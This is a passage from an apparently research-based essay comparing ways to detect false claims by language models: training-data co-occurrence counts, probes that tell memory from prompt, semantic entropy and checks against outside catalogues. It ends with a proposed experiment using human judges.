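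On questions without a supporting passage, counts based on the question scored about 0.6. The probability that the model gave to its own answer was a better guide and doesn't require access to the training data. Adding the counts to this probability raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of questions and from 71.2% to 72.8% on another. On a third set, accuracy rose much more, from 58.8% to 72.7%. But in Zhang and colleagues' examples of errors that the counts helped to catch, the model had answered only "Q:", copying the format of the prompt, and anyone can see without the training data that this is not an answer.

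Counting two names together gives more specific evidence. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, describe a system that does this while a model writes:

1. It checks how often the names in the question occur in the training data. If they are rare, it looks for relevant documents in Wikipedia before the model answers.
2. After each sentence, it extracts the pairs of names that the sentence connects, such as a film director and his mother.
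3. It counts the passages of up to 1,000 tokens that contain both names. If the count for any pair is zero, it searches Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence.

In one test, a model identified Anna Żuławski as the mother of the Polish director Xawery Żuławski. The two names never occurred together in the corpus, so the system looked up his mother and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

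Min and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from each of two sets of questions to see what the system missed. A zero count flagged 52% of the false sentences in one set and 47% in the other. In most missed cases, the names occurred together but the model had stated the wrong relationship between them. Checking whether the names and the relationship occurred as an exact phrase raised the detection rates to 81% and 77%.

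These figures don't include a false alarm rate, because the sample contained only wrong answers. The rate for exact phrases could be high, since Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the five-token sequences in one set of ordinary questions never appeared in their corpus.

Min and colleagues' system also improved the answers of models whose training data they couldn't see. They used OLMo 2's corpus as a substitute, and GPT-5's score on one set of questions rose to 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative. They attribute this to overlap between the companies' training data, but the corpus may also have helped because, at 4 trillion tokens, it is a good reference source. If two names never occur together in it, that is some evidence against a connection between them, whichever model made the claim. To that extent, how often the names occur together is outside evidence about the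 claim as well as evidence about its origin.

### Telling memory from the prompt

Brink and colleagues studied a narrower question about origins. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. They made the training examples from Wikipedia passages. If the model already knew a name, they removed it from the passage so that the model had to remember it. If the model didn't know the name, they left it in the passage for the model to read.

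The best probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on new examples of this kind. On two sets of questions written by other researchers, accuracy ranged from 92% to 99%. Part of this success may come from wording, because classifiers that were given only the passages scored about 0.66. In a harder test, where the right answer appeared in the prompt in an unrelated context, a simple version of the probe scored 0.72 and a more complex one did little better than chance.

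Models made more errors when they used the wrong source. The error rate was up to 70% higher when a model had to rely on memory but used an irrelevant passage, and about 30% higher when it had to use the passage but relied on memory. If 20% of answers from the right source were wrong, the error rates for the wrong source would be up to 34% and about 26%. Most answers from the wrong source would still be right, and a model that always used the right source would still make many errors.

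The probe would not help with Varnholt's birthday if the user supplied no document, because it would report "memory" whether the model had learned the date from a transcript of the register or made it up.

### Tests that need no training data

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "14 March 1821" and "the fourteenth of March 1821" count as the same answer. In its simplest form, the semantic entropy is

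$$-\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If a model gives ten different birthdays in ten attempts, the result is about 2.3. If six answers agree on one date and four on another, it is 0.67, and if all ten agree, it is 0.

This is a good way to look for guesses, but it can't detect a misprint that the model has learned and always repeats, which a search of the training data might find. Models can also be fairly consistent about things they never learned. On one set of Ye and colleagues' questions about later events, the 32-billion-parameter model chose its most common answer 79% of the time on average but was right only 44% of the time.

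Checking a claim against an outside source tests the claim itself. Smith and colleagues graded their references with SourceVerify, a service that looks for a matching publication in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other catalogues. They compared its results with 301 ratings by human reviewers. The service never confirmed a reference that the reviewers considered fake, but it failed to confirm 11% of the real ones. The real references it missed all contained a mistake, such as a wrong year. Smith co-founded the service, but the comparison excluded his ratings.

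| Test | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flagged claims that would be false if 20% of all claims were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name appears once in the training data (Ye and colleagues) | 80% | 43% | 32% |
| Names never appear together (Min and colleagues) | 47–52% | Not measured | Unknown |
| The same test with a check for the exact phrase (Min and colleagues) | 77–81% | Not measured | Unknown |
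| No match in outside catalogues (Smith and colleagues) | 100% | 11% | 69% |

The rows describe different kinds of claims, so the comparison between them isn't fair. Scholarly references are unusually easy to check because large catalogues list most of them, while no such catalogue exists for the birthdays of provincial engineers. But where a good outside source is available, the evidence on origins doesn't suggest that tracing a claim would be a better test of whether it is false than checking that source.

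### Persuasion and related errors

Chatbots can argue people into believing conspiracy theories, but a count of training documents stays the same however well someone argues, which is one reason to prefer evidence about origins. This advantage is smaller once an investigator has to explain what the documents mean. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers whether the answers were right or wrong, while links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. A list of training documents that judges can open and read might help them as the links did, but a fluent account of how the model got confused might act more like the explanations and persuade them to reject a true claim.

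A better reason is that origins can predict errors nobody has checked. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that a model that invents references on rural school dropout will also do badly on many other obscure topics. An investigator who recognises a recurring pattern in a model's references can predict more specific errors. For example, Qwen3 8B used "Smith" as an author's surname in all 24 topics, and eight of the nine political science references from the smallest Llama model cited the same 1971 book with different publication years.

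But a critic can also predict errors by checking a sample of claims. If a critic looks up 50 of a model's references on a topic and finds that 30 are false, the overall share of false references on that topic is probably between about 46% and 74%. This doesn't require access to the training data. Origins are more helpful when the critic can't check a sample, or wants to predict errors on a topic the model hasn't yet written about.

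### Explanations fitted after the fact

An investigator who already knows that a claim is false can nearly always find an origin that seems to explain it. If the training data mention Varnholt's brother, the investigator can say that the model confused the two men; if they discuss Varnholt's bridges, that the model recognized his name; and if they contain nothing about him, that the model guessed. Each explanation may be correct, but an investigator who would accept any of them has not shown that origins predict falsehood.

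*HALoGEN* (2025) sorts false claims by whether the pretraining data contained the correct fact, an incorrect one or neither, and a claim can belong to both of the first two groups. For example, a corpus might contain news articles that say Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya. These categories are useful for studying errors, but finding such documents doesn't show which answer is false, because the corpus would contain both kinds whether the model answered "Hawaii" or "Kenya".

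Investigators can avoid this problem by choosing the rule before they learn whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues' rule that a count of zero triggers a search meets this standard. An account of how a model confused two brothers meets it only if the investigator said in advance what evidence would count as confusion, and then looked for the same evidence behind true claims.

### Cost

Tracing can also take more work than looking up the answer. To check a single birthday, for example, it would be much easier to write to the archive. An index of OLMo 2's pretraining corpus is about 28 terabytes, and Min and colleagues estimate that building it takes about 100 hours on 128 processors. Estimating influence or retraining a model requires far more computation, and attribution methods often fail to find the source even when researchers know what it is.

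Counts compare better when there are many claims to check, because each count takes only milliseconds once the index exists. Min and colleagues use counts to decide which claims to look up. On one set of questions, their system made 1.7 lookups per question and got 35.0% right. A system that looked something up after every sentence made 6.5 lookups per question and got 14.6% right, apparently because irrelevant documents made the model's answers worse. A single lookup before answering came closer to the count-based system, with 29.7% right.

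### An experiment that would compare them

The existing studies with human judges don't measure whether origins or arguments better predict that a claim is false. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated the passages behind a model's answers 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness in judging whether the answers were correct. But the passages came from documents the user had supplied rather than from training data, and a high rating doesn't show that people judged more accurately.

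A direct comparison would need a model with public training data and could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect the model's answers to questions about subjects from famous to obscure, and check every answer against outside records that the judges won't see.
2. One team writes a report on the origin of each answer, and another writes the best arguments for and against it. Neither team knows which answers are true, and both have the same amount of time.
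3. The researchers randomly assign judges to see the answer alone, the origin report, the arguments, or both. Each judge estimates the probability that the answer is false.
4. The researchers compare how many false and true answers each group flags, separately for famous and obscure subjects.

The second team should write one set of arguments with access to archives and another without. Otherwise, if arguments predict false claims better than origins do, the reason might only be that archives contain good evidence, such as parish registers for birthdays.

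The experiment would have to be fairly large. The researchers would need about 290 false answers in each group to distinguish reliably, by the usual statistical standards, between a method that catches 70% of false answers and one that catches 80%. If 20% of the model's answers were false, each group would need about 1,450 answers.

Some judges should also receive an origin report that the team wrote about a different answer, with the names changed to fit. If these reports made judges just as doubtful as the real ones did, the judges would be responding to a plausible story rather than to evidence about the claim. Finally, the researchers could ask every judge to predict how often the model would be wrong about related subjects. If origins have an advantage over arguments, it would most likely appear in these predictions.
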